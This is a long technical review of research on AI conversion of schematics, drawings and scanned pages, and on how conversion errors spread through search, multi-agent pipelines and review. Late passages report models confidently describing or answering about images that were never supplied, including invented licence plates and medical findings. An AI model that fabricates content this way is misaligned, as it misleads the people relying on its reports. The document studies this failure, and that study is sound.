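A bad netlist can look convincing. In *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design*, Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan (2026) gave the 2024 model GPT-4o a picture of a comparator, a circuit that detects which of two voltages is higher. Of the 11 transistors in the picture, 7 are PMOS and 4 are NMOS, two types that switch on under opposite voltages. GPT-4o's best netlist also has 11, but 3 are PMOS and 8 are NMOS.

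At least four transistors in the netlist have the wrong type, and the connections are wrong too. The drawing connects the two input voltages to the gates of two transistors, the terminals that control them, but the netlist connects the voltages to the drains, which carry the current being controlled. Checking only the number of components would have missed these errors because the total is correct.

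The same researchers tested two systems, specialised for this job using other people's data, on 30 pictures of more complex circuits. Neither produced correct netlists reliably, and one result left out a transistor. The researchers tested newer models such as Gemini 3.1 only on writing a comparator netlist from a text request, which doesn't measure how well those models read a drawing.

*SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) gets much better results by giving the language model less to do. An object detector first draws a box around each component. The software then erases the components, leaving only the wires, and groups the pixels that touch. Each group that reaches at least two components becomes a node, and the places where it meets their boxes show which terminals it connects.

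Two wires that cross without joining also touch on the page, so SINA makes two copies of the image for each crossing and cuts a different wire in each. It traces the connections in both copies and merges the results. An OCR program reads labels such as R1 and 10 kΩ. GPT-4o then matches the labels to the components and writes the netlist, with the original image as an additional input.

The software therefore takes the connections from the lines on the page, which leaves little opportunity for a language model's predictions to change them. The software can still misread a broken or smudged line.

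SINA's headline accuracy of 96.67% is the product of three scores on 40 schematics: 97.55% for text, 99.7% for finding components and 99.4% for structure. It isn't the share of circuits converted correctly. Counting whole circuits is more useful. Of the 40 netlists, 39 ran in a simulator, 37 had the right connections and 36 gave the right output to within 5%. One netlist had the right topology but swapped the labels of resistors R1 and R2, so the circuit behaved differently. This is another misassociation, probably from the step that relies on GPT-4o.

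The 40 schematics also contained no wire crossings, because the rival tool in the comparison couldn't handle them. In a separate test, SINA found 87% of crossings and reported no false ones. If it misses a crossing, it will presumably treat the two wires as one node and create a short circuit in the netlist. If errors are independent, it would find every crossing in a schematic with five of them only about half the time (0.87⁵).

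Conn
ection errors were also the most common problem in hand-drawn circuits, though the numbers are tiny. *Sketch2Sim* (October 2026) reports that four of 50 circuits failed, three of them with connection errors. Misread values and missed components each affected two.

General systems can also solve many circuit problems directly from a diagram. Yang, An and colleagues tested nine systems in August 2026, and the best solved 84.8% of 1,000 textbook problems. Solving a problem requires reading the diagram as well as calculating, so this system must have read most of the diagrams well enough. But textbook figures are usually small and clean, and the question supplies context that a converter wouldn't have.

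### Producing a drawing is a different skill

The most striking gains of late 2026 have been in making drawings. For *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (2026), the architect Stephen Gallagher gave 13 models his rough sketches of a simple house and a full drawing set for another house as a reference. He found that models from 2025 and early 2026 mostly produced cartoonish drawings, and that none released before September could draw the floor plans without significant errors. Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, produced a set he judged good enough for a building permit.

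The test used one house and one judge, and the models didn't get equal help. Gallagher gave Opus 5.5 the most feedback, including two rounds of marked-up drawings, because its first draft was already the best. He gave the weakest models none. The ranking at the top is therefore probably right, but Opus 5.5's final drawings show what it can do with an architect's guidance.

Reading old drawings has no such check. Gallagher knew what the house should look like and could mark whatever was wrong, but people convert thousands of archived sheets precisely because nobody has time to read them. There is also only one correct answer to where an existing pipe leads, whereas a new house can have many acceptable designs.

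CivilCADBench measured reading and producing on the same models. Besides answering questions, each model had to redraw printed pages as editable CAD files, put every line on the correct layer (a named group such as reinforcement or dimensions), and adapt a drawing to new measurements:

| Model (November 2026) | Questions on one sheet | Redrawn page, overall score | Correct lines on correct layers | Changed values right in a new design |
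|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3 | 91.2 | 59.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5 | 90.4 | 58.9 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 59.8 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.4 | 81.3 | 63.2 | 37.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.4 | 76.1 | 70.8 | 19.2 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol but redrew pages far better, so a buyer can't infer how well a model reads from how well it draws. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question takes one fact, while producing a file takes all of them. By that reasoning, converting a page is closer to redrawing it than to answering questions about it, and a high question score alone is weak evidence that a model will convert pages well.

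The layer scores are another reason to use the native CAD file if it still exists, since its layers can be read directly. Printing the file discards its layers, so two files with the same lines on different layers can produce identical prints. A model can guess a line's layer from its thickness, style and what it appears to show, but GPT-6 Astra guessed correctly for only about 62% of the points it had placed correctly.

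## Do conversion errors change the final answer?

Most conversion errors don't change the final answer, because they affect parts of the page that nobody asks about. Suppose the vessel's data sheet has 40 values and the wall calculation uses three of them. If a converter misreads one value at random, there is a 3 in 40 chance, or 7.5%, that the calculation uses that value.

### Why search tolerates bad text

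Search has some protection of its own, because a document about a subject usually repeats the words for it. Suppose a converter gets each character wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A word of n letters comes through intact with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If the document uses the word k times, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]ᵏ.

At a 5% character error rate, an eight-letter word that appears once survives 66% of the time. If it appears three times, at least one copy survives 96% of the time. At a 20% error rate, those figures fall to 17% and 42%, and it takes ten copies to reach 84%.

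The US standards institute NIST tested search on damaged text in 1996, in the "confusion track" of its fifth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-5). Kantor and Voorhees, in *The TREC-5 Confusion Track*, describe the task as known-item search, in which a system has to find one particular document, here among about 55,600 from the 1994 Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Five teams received 49 queries, such as one for theft data on the Chevrolet Corsica. They searched the correct text, an OCR version with about 5% of characters wrong and, in most cases, a version with about 20% wrong, made from page images at reduced resolution.

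The main score was mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the target document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the first 1,000 results. The two teams with the best results on clean text were ETH, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, and the company CLARITECH:

| Text searched (1996) | ETH: score | ETH: targets in top ten | CLARITECH: score | CLARITECH: targets in top ten |
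|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0.74 | 45 of 49 | 0.73 | 44 of 49 |
| About 5% of characters wrong | 0.57 | 37 of 49 | 0.40 | 30 of 49 |
| About 20% of characters wrong | 0.50 | 33 of 49 | 0.21 | 21 of 49 |

With 20% of characters wrong, ETH still ranked two-thirds of the targets in the top ten. But its figures are for its best run at each error rate, and the method that did best at 5% scored only 0.32 at 20%.

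CLARITECH's software replaced each word missing from its dictionary with the most likely word, given the rest of the sentence. On the worst text, ETH's best method gave a document credit for anything that closely resembled a query word. Other differences between the systems may have contributed to the gap, but choosing one guess discards the alternatives, and converters that rewrite words do the same.

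A search can fail suddenly as the error rate rises, and average scores don't show this. CLARITECH's system ranked one target document first on both the correct text and the version with a 5% error rate, but 927th on the version with a 20% error rate. NIST chose known-item searches, in which a user looks for a specific document, because people tend to search for such documents using names, technical terms and other rare words, which errors damage most.

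Good converters now misread far fewer than 5% of characters in clean prose, so their errors should rarely affect a search for a topic. Errors matter more on harder pages. Keyword search does poorly on benchmarks of multilingual and visually complex documents. *Retrieval or Representation?* (March 2026) found that better transcription alone recovered most of the lost performance, which researchers had blamed on how keyword search matches words.

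### Two routes to a wrong answer

A conversion error can keep the system from finding the right passage, or it can put a wrong value in the passage the system finds.

Suppose the vessel's tag is V-1042 and appears once on its data sheet. If the converter reads it as V-1842, a search for V-1042 may miss the sheet. The downstream model might then report that it has no data, which the user can see. But if the search returns a similar vessel's sheet instead, the model may answer with that vessel's pressure.

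If the converter gets the tag right but turns 1.8 into 1.3, the search still finds the passage, because it matches the words in the question and the question doesn't contain the answer. Repetition therefore protects the words used to find a passage, but not a number that appears in it only once. Negations are just as vulnerable. If the converter drops the "not" from "not suitable for hydrogen service", a search for hydrogen service still finds the note, which now reads "suitable for hydrogen service".

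### Measuring the loss at each stage

*OCR Hinders RAG*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced OHRBench, a benchmark that measures searching and answering separately. The version published at ICCV 2025 has 1,261 PDFs totalling 8,561 pages. The PDFs include legal, financial, academic and administrative documents, textbooks, manuals and newspapers. GPT-4o wrote 15,317 questions from human-corrected text, and the researchers cut these to 8,498, partly by removing any that GPT-4o could answer without the document. The evidence for an answer may be in plain text, a table, a formula or a chart. Some questions instead depend on reading order, because the answer draws on two paragraphs separated by a column break or a table.

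The retrieval score measures how much of the evidence appears in the passages the search returns. For the answering score, the downstream model gets the converted text of the right page, so the search plays no part. The overall score covers both steps together. The results average two search methods and two small downstream models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B:

| Source of the text (2025) | Retrieval | Answering from the right page | Overall |
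|---|---|---|---|
| Text corrected by people | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 36.3 | 30.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.1 | 29.5 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Nougat | 40.8 | 25.5 | 22.2 |

These figures come from the paper's supplement. In the main paper, MinerU is slightly ahead of Marker, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. All the models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current converters.

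Text from the best converter, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored about 15% lower than the corrected text at each stage and 14% lower overall. The overall loss is smaller than the sum of the two, probably because a badly converted page is harder both to find and to read, and a question that fails at both stages counts as only one wrong answer. The downstream models' own limits lowered scores far more than conversion errors did, since the models scored only 36.1 even with corrected text.

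The loss varied widely with the type of evidence. On chart questions, the overall score fell from 32.9 with corrected text to 19.0 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 9.3 with MinerU, which can't read charts. On reading-order questions, the score fell from 18.7 to 8.8 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but only to 17.8 with MinerU, which orders paragraphs by rule. On manuals, the documents closest to engineering work, the score fell only 2.1 points from 44.4 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

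The table results are good evidence that many conversion errors are harmless. Zhang and colleagues found wrong text in 75% of the table blocks that Qwen2.5-VL converted and structural errors in 60%, but the overall score on table questions fell only from 34.6 to 31.1.

That small drop may understate the effect of conversion errors, though, because OHRBench scores answers by the words they share with the correct one. If the correct answer is "1.8 MPa" and the model answers "1.3 MPa", one of the two words matches, so the wrong answer gets half credit.

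### Wrong content and untidy formatting

Zhang and colleagues also tested which kinds of error make the final answer worse. To produce semantic noise, their term for wrong content, they added creases, shadows, blur and specks to page images at three levels of severity, then ran MinerU, GOT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on those images. To produce formatting noise, they used rules to add clutter to the corrected text, such as stray bold markers, false headings and extra spacing commands in formulas.

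The study compared semantic and formatting noise by the share of questions whose evidence had changed noticeably. As semantic noise rose from mild to severe, affecting more than 60% of questions, most search methods and models lost nearly half their score. Searching by meaning, with embeddings, gave no more protection than matching keywords. Formatting noise hardly affected questions about plain text. On tables, formulas and charts, it lowered retrieval scores by at most 12.7% and answer scores by at most 9.1%.

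Even under severe noise, about half of Qwen2-7B's correct answers were to questions whose evidence contained errors. These questions made up 61% to 66% of the total, so the model answered them correctly half to two-thirds as often as the rest. A stronger model can ignore clutter but can't recover a number missing from the text. The larger Qwen2-72B beat Qwen2-7B on the affected questions by 9.4 percentage points with formatting noise, but by only 3.5 with semantic noise.

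The table format also matters, even when the content is correct. HTML tables were the hardest to find by search, while Markdown tables were the hardest to answer questions from because Markdown can't represent merged cells.

The same converter can also suit one downstream model but not another. With text from Microsoft's Azure OCR service, Qwen2-7B scored 2.4 points lower than with corrected text, its smallest loss among the three converters. Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.9 points with Azure's text and did better with MinerU's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Azure's formatting tags caused the drop. A third model, Ext2Gen-8B-R2, scored higher with every converter but lost 4.0 points with Azure's text, more than Qwen2-7B did. Upgrading the downstream model can therefore raise scores while increasing the loss from conversion.

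GPT-4o's questions may not resemble what people ask, so the researchers rewrote 100 of them by hand. Scores mostly fell, but the converters' ranking stayed the same.

They also compared converted text with VisRAG, a system that searches page images and answers from them. With Qwen2-VL-7B answering in every case, VisRAG scored 40.2, Qwen2.5-VL's text 40.6 and corrected text 46.8. Images did better than Qwen2.5-VL's text on charts (30.6 against 22.7) and worse on plain text (50.7 against 54.1). In the paper's first version, from 2024, giving a model both the image and the OCR text raised scores by up to 24.5%, bringing them close to the scores for corrected text.

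### Correct characters, wrong meaning

A converter can get every character right and still cause a wrong answer. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract with some of its terms struck through. Lines through "ninety (90)" and "$5,000" leave a delivery deadline of sixty days and a daily penalty of $2,000. The converter kept all the words but dropped the lines, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The downstream model failed to identify which terms applied and attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract.

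Engineers cross out old values too. If someone had crossed out 1.3 on the vessel's sheet and written 1.8 beside it, the converted text might read "1.3 1.8 MPa", which loses the strikethrough but has a character error rate of zero.

Sun and colleagues presented their benchmark in the industry track of the ACL conference in July 2026. It has 570 documents from real business use, covering 11 difficult types and a set of normal pages. Ten converters processed the same documents. The software then split the text into chunks of at most 256 tokens, retrieved 100 candidate chunks and passed the best ten to GPT-5, and another model graded the answers. These later steps were the same for every converter, so any difference in the answers came from the conversion.

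For nine of the difficult types, the paper gives both average conversion accuracy and the average share of correct answers:

| Document type (2026) | Conversion accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaningful styling (colour, underlining, crossing-out) | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Very high resolution | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
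| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that cross pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

Watermarks and busy backgrounds garble some characters, but the rest of the page can make up for them, so answers were better than expected from the conversion scores. Styled documents had some of the worst answers despite having the second-best conversion score.

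That comparison has two weaknesses. First, people wrote the questions for styled documents specifically to ask about underlined, bold or red text, whereas GPT-5 wrote most of the others. The low score reflects what happens when a question depends on styling, but doesn't measure how often real questions do. Second, Sun and colleagues warn of failures despite low character or word error rates, but their results by document type use a broader accuracy score, and 82.9% isn't especially high, so the contract is a clearer example of that kind of failure.

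To find out where the answers went wrong, they compared text from one of the converters, PaddleOCR-VL, with text that people had checked. The table gives the drop in percentage points:

| Document type | Drop in evidence found | Drop in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very long pages | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Very wide pages | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Multiple columns | 19.6 | 32.0 |
| Tables that cross pages | 11.1 | 22.0 |
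| Meaningful styling | 10.6 | 41.2 |

On very long and very wide pages, the two drops were almost equal, so failed searches probably explain most of the wrong answers. With styled text, the search usually found the passage, but the conversion had removed the information needed to answer the question. Tables that cross pages had both problems, which is a concern for any data sheet longer than one page.

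The pattern held when the researchers changed the search method or the way they split the text. The size of the loss is less certain, because the paper reports 100% accuracy with checked text in one analysis and 89.76% in another.

Giving GPT-5 the images of the retrieved pages instead of their text lowered its average accuracy from 73.54% to 52.92%. The main exception was styled documents, where accuracy rose from 40.32% to 51.58%, presumably because the images still show which text is crossed out.

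### Which tasks tolerate errors

Conversion errors generally do little harm to finding documents on a topic, sorting them by subject or summarising them, because these tasks draw on many words at once. Looking up a single value is more vulnerable, because the answer depends on the converter correctly reading that value, its unit, its label and the tag that leads the search to the right sheet.

Calculations that use many values are less tolerant still, because a single misread value is enough to make a total wrong.

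A conversion error can make a filtered list incomplete even when every number in the list is correct. If an engineer asks for every vessel with a design pressure above 1.5 MPa and the converter misread one vessel's 1.8 as 1.3, that vessel is left off, and nothing in the list shows that it is missing. A search for sheets that mention a hazard will also miss a sheet if the converter dropped its only mention of that hazard.

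Engineering questions often involve a tag, a number or a restriction, so they tend to have little tolerance for conversion errors. OHRBench's small loss on manuals is weak reassurance, because the score averages over all types of question and gives half credit for an answer with the wrong pressure.

### Measuring the effect in one system

A company can measure how conversion errors affect its own answers by running the same questions three times. It should use real questions from its engineers and have someone check the text of the pages that contain the answers. In the first run, the system searches and answers from the checked text. In the second, it searches the converted text but replaces each passage it finds with the checked version before the downstream model reads it. In the third, it uses the converted text throughout.

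Failed searches cause the drop in correct answers from the first run to the second, and wrong content in the passages found causes the drop from the second to the third. In an invented example, the system answers 460 of 500 questions correctly in the first run, 445 in the second and 420 in the third. Conversion has then led to 40 fewer correct answers, 15 because of failed searches and 25 because of wrong content. A better search method could recover at most the 15.

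The tester should count wrong answers separately from missing ones, as in a test of the converter alone. A missing answer here is a reply that the system found nothing.

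## Do later models and reviewers notice?

In that invented example, the company lost 25 correct answers out of 500 because the passages contained wrong content. Such errors would matter less if somebody noticed them in time. After the conversion changes the vessel's 1.8 MPa to 1.3 MPa, the model that does the calculation could still flag the error, and so could the engineer who signs the calculation.

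### What the text alone can reveal

A reviewer who has only the converted text is in the same position as the downstream model and can't tell a misread 1.3 from a real one. The decision to flag a sheet can depend only on the text, so

P(flag | this text, misread) = P(flag | this text, correct).

Anyone who flags 70% of the misread sheets will also flag 70% of the correct sheets with the same text. If one in 1,000 of these sheets is misread, flagging them all produces 999 false alarms and catches one error.

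A reviewer is more likely to notice a wrong value if something else in the text conflicts with it. Suppose the company always tests its vessels at 1.3 times the design pressure, and the sheet gives a test pressure of 2.34 MPa. The design pressure should then be 1.8 MPa, so a reviewer who knows the rule has a reason to open the scan if the text gives a different figure. This consistency check can't confirm that the text matches the page. It doesn't help with a value that nothing else in the text depends on, and it fails if the test pressure ended up in a different chunk.

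Calculations from a wrong value make the text look more consistent without adding any evidence, so repeating the wall calculation doesn't expose the misread pressure.

### Altered figures in a chain of four agents

In work for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Singh and Pawar measured how often a model detects a wrong number passing through their financial-report pipeline. An agent called the Researcher extracts figures from company filings, and the Analyst computes changes and ratios from them. The Writer then writes 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks it for internal consistency without seeing the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

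The pipeline answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark that has questions with known answers about US company filings. Right after the Researcher's step, software altered 346 figures, two or three per question, moving dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, acting as a forensic auditor with no access to the filings. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with reference material, including the correct answers and the Researcher's unaltered text, and allowed differences of up to 1%.

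| Output examined (2026) | Flagged by GPT-4o without the source | Flagged by comparison with reference figures | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's rate fell by 21.1 points along the chain, and more than half of that drop came when the Analyst turned raw figures into ratios and growth rates. The program's rate fell by about 25 points, even though it had the right answers.

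Part of the decline may occur because a short narrative leaves out many numbers. Singh and Pawar calculate detection as a share of all 346 errors, so a wrong figure that the Writer dropped apparently counts as one that the auditor missed. In a later experiment without checks, 96.8% of the altered figures were detectable in the Researcher's text, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report.

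If figures dropped out at the same rate in the auditor experiment, GPT-4o flagged up to 84% of the errors still in the final report (50.9/60.7), compared with 74% at the start (72.0/96.8). This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models as agents, and GPT-4o may have received credit for flagging a growth rate whose underlying figure had dropped out. Still, the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% doesn't establish that the surviving errors became harder to spot. Some of the 82 errors (23.7%) that neither detector found in the final reports may also have dropped out before the detectors could flag them.

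The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o, and an auditor that flagged every number would score 100%. The comparison between models is hard to interpret for the same reason. Given the Researcher's text, where the errors are easiest to find, Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B 87.0%. Qwen may be much better than Llama at finding errors, or it may just flag more numbers, whether or not they are wrong.

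All the models found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar's explanation is that a large company's costs can be far wrong and still look normal. Scepticism can't fix that, and the vessel's pressure has the same problem. The models may also have remembered some of the real figures, since the filings are public, whereas a private company's data sheet is unlikely to be in any model's training data. Access to the source doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In LlamaIndex's test of Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge, the model had the page and still often chose the worse of two faulty outputs.

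### Checking at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions. The first had no checks. The second used a program to compare the finished report with reference figures. The third used the same program at all three handoffs, where it marked wrong figures and gave the next agent a correction. This time the program accepted differences of up to 2% to allow for rounding.

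| Result (2026) | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at handoffs cut the share of surviving errors by almost three-quarters, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

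The comparison with the end check is much weaker evidence. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, and they describe timing as the only difference. But the end check could only flag errors, not change the report, so the 2.3-point improvement over no check is presumably variation between runs. In an office, a reviewer who finds a wrong figure sends the report back. A fair test of timing would let the end check return the work to the Researcher or replace the figure itself.

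The correction rate was 26.6% even with no checks, probably because correct copies of the figure appeared elsewhere in the text. The checks at handoffs therefore added about 27 points, not 54. In 87 of the 266 cases that the checks flagged, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent failed to put the right one in its place.

Those gaps help explain why the most accurate reports scored lowest for consistency. The evaluator did not have the source, so it could score a smooth report based on a false figure above a correct report with a gap. The difference in scores may also be partly noise, since the versions with no check and with an end check differed by 0.28 points even though neither changed the text.

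### Why three checks did little more than one

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for predicting how many errors get through. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares that escape the checks at the three handoffs, they multiply them:

s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The predicted survival rate was 10.6%, or about 37 of the 346 errors. The measured rate was 16.2%, or 56 errors. The paper attributes the gap to format changes, rounding and unit conversions that the program failed to match, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

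A more basic problem is that the formula multiplies rates that appear to be shares of all 346 errors. Multiplying is correct only if s₂ is calculated from the errors that escaped the Researcher's check, and s₃ from those that escaped both earlier checks. The check on the Researcher's text flagged 75.4% of the 346 errors, or 261. All three checks together flagged 76.9%, or 266, so the later two added only five.

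The check on the Researcher's text missed 85 errors, and 80 of those got past both later checks. That is 94%, whereas the formula uses 0.483 × 0.893, or 43%. Using the correct conditional rate gives 0.246 × 0.94 ≈ 0.231, so 23.1% of errors escaped every check. Fewer remained in the final reports, probably because the Writer or the Reviewer dropped some of the figures anyway.

Running the same program three times should produce overlapping misses. If it can't match "71.2B" to the reference figure at one handoff, it will probably fail at the next. Singh and Pawar's explanation about formats fits this, but it leads to a different conclusion about adding checks. A company that repeats one check at every handoff shouldn't multiply the escape rates to estimate how many errors get past all of them, and it needs checks that fail for different reasons.

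The 89.3% escape rate at the last handoff is also misleading because only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text for the program to find. It flagged 10.7% of the original 346, which could be more than 40% of those remaining. The paper describes errors at this stage as almost impossible to recover, but the escape rate doesn't support that.

The 75.4% result is the most reliable. A single check on the raw figures, before any calculation or rewriting, produced nearly all of the effect. In an image-to-text pipeline, the equivalent check would come directly after the converter.

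### How misread pages differ

Singh and Pawar altered figures in correct text rather than converting images, and real conversion errors can fall outside the range of sizes they tested. The vessel's error, a drop of 28%, falls within that range. But when GLM-OCR turned $426,370 into $420,370 on a bill of lading, the figure changed by only 1.4%, and Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they didn't test errors below 5%. The program at the handoffs would have accepted this error even with the correct figure to compare, because it allowed a 2% difference.

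A correct number attached to the wrong label could also get through. If the converter puts the test pressure of 2.34 MPa in the design-pressure row, a program that only checks for matching numbers may find 2.34 in the reference material and accept the entry.

The reference material is the biggest difference. A company that already had every design pressure in a reliable database wouldn't need to read them from scans. Without that database, the check has to get the correct value from the page image, which it can also misread. The 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast for scanned documents.

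### Damaged and missing documents

Models might notice more when the source is obviously damaged or isn't there at all. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, tested 24 models on this with FailSafeQA, a benchmark of 220 examples from US companies' annual reports. They simulated OCR errors by deleting, replacing and inserting characters, with a probability of up to 10% per character. They also supplied an irrelevant report, or no report at all, in which case a good answer would decline and explain the problem. Another model graded the responses. These are the percentages of acceptable responses for six of the models:

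| Model (2025) | Clean report | Report with OCR errors | Irrelevant report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| o3-mini | 98 | 90 | 67 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 | 51 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 | 92 | 89 | 68 |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 96 | 89 | 95 | 66 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86 | 69 | 54 | 34 |

Most of the models coped well with damaged text, but that is weak evidence that they would catch silent errors. Random character changes leave broken words that a model can detect and often repair from context, while a wrong digit in a pressure value still leaves a well-formed number. The benchmark also scores models on correct answers, so it doesn't show whether they would warn anyone about the damage.

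The models did much worse when they should have declined. o3-mini gave an unacceptable response 41% of the time, averaged over the irrelevant and missing reports. On writing tasks, such as blog posts, GPT-4o's rate of proper refusals fell from 50% to 25%, and o3-mini's from 63% to 27%. An agent that writes reports from another agent's notes does this kind of writing.

Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, the company that makes Palmyra-Fin, which they rank first. Their overall score combines R, the share of questions that a model answers acceptably in every version, with G, its rate of proper refusals:

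score = (1 + β²)RG / (β²G + R).

With β set to 0.5, which gives refusals more weight, Palmyra-Fin scores 0.81 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.80. With equal weights (β = 1), the two are practically level, so the ranking at the top depends on β. All these models are now old, and the size of the gap between answering and declining is more interesting than which model ranks first.

Ordinary software can detect an empty upload before any model receives the question, as Kamble and colleagues point out, but it can't detect a well-formed report about the wrong company.

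### Answers about images that aren't there

Removing an image is a simple way to test whether a model notices that it has nothing to read. OpenAI did this for *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) by removing every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for saying that it couldn't do the task. GPT-5's result therefore shows that training can teach a model to notice a missing image in conditions much like those in its training.

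The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, has new results for the same benchmark:

| Missing-image test (December 2025) | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI said in August that the test counted deceptive responses and in December that it counted attempted answers, so the 9% and the later figures may not be comparable. But GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 on the same test. OpenAI says this is because some prompts had strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and the newer model prioritized following them over declining to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse when the requirements were lenient.

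The strict version is closer to how pipelines work, because a program that passes a model's output to the next step usually requires a number or a fixed set of fields. If the format has no way to report a missing image, a model that follows it exactly has to invent something. Adding a "source missing" field takes little work, although the lenient results suggest that some models would still answer instead of using it.

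Newer models may notice more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which models got tasks that need web search while the search tool wasn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This large improvement might not carry over to images. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 failed only 9.1% of the time with broken browsing tools, but it answered questions about missing images at least half the time.

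In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Mirage* that models from several companies had the problem. They removed the images from questions in 20 categories and counted how often each model described visual details without expressing doubt, which they call the mirage effect. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did this more than 60% of the time on average. When prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5's rate is far above the 9% that OpenAI reported, perhaps because the questions and the definition of failure were different.

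The descriptions included specific licence plates and expiry dates, and they read just like descriptions of real images. A converter that behaves this way after a failed upload would pass a complete, believable page to the downstream model, and nothing in the text would prompt that model to decline. The invented details weren't always typical. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose absent medical images, 200 times for each image type, it reported disease much more often than a normal result.

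A model can answer questions about an image correctly without receiving the image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. A company that tests its pipeline with questions whose answers are easy to guess could therefore miss a broken image feed.

A separate program can look for the mismatch. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 vision-language models in June and found that they answered confidently without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. Their detector uses CLIP, a model that measures how well images and text match, to compare the question with each part of the image before releasing an answer. The detector cut the rate to 7.5%, but it misclassified 16.5% of inputs when sorting them into related, unrelated, and blank or noisy images. It also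 needs the image, so it can only run where the image is still available, which in many pipelines means at the converter.

The hardest case is a plausible image of the wrong thing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) describes training that stopped models from answering questions about blank images. The remaining failures were mostly on real images that were the right kind but not the ones the questions were about, and the trained model also declined some questions it could have answered. For the engineer's question, the wrong image would be the data sheet of a similar vessel, which is also what a search is most likely to return by mistake.

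### What people catch

The Xerox fault was a natural experiment in whether people notice errors when they have only a copy. Some users may have spotted and corrected wrong digits without telling anyone, but the fault stayed out of public view for about eight years. The errors that came to light had clues beside them, such as the cost that was out of order in its table, but someone reading a single pressure on a data sheet would have no such clue.

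OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes a rare direct comparison of people and a model as fact-checkers, though it tested ordinary ChatGPT answers, not converted pages. A model with web access extracted claims and judged whether they were true, and people independently judged the same claims. The model and the people agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did.

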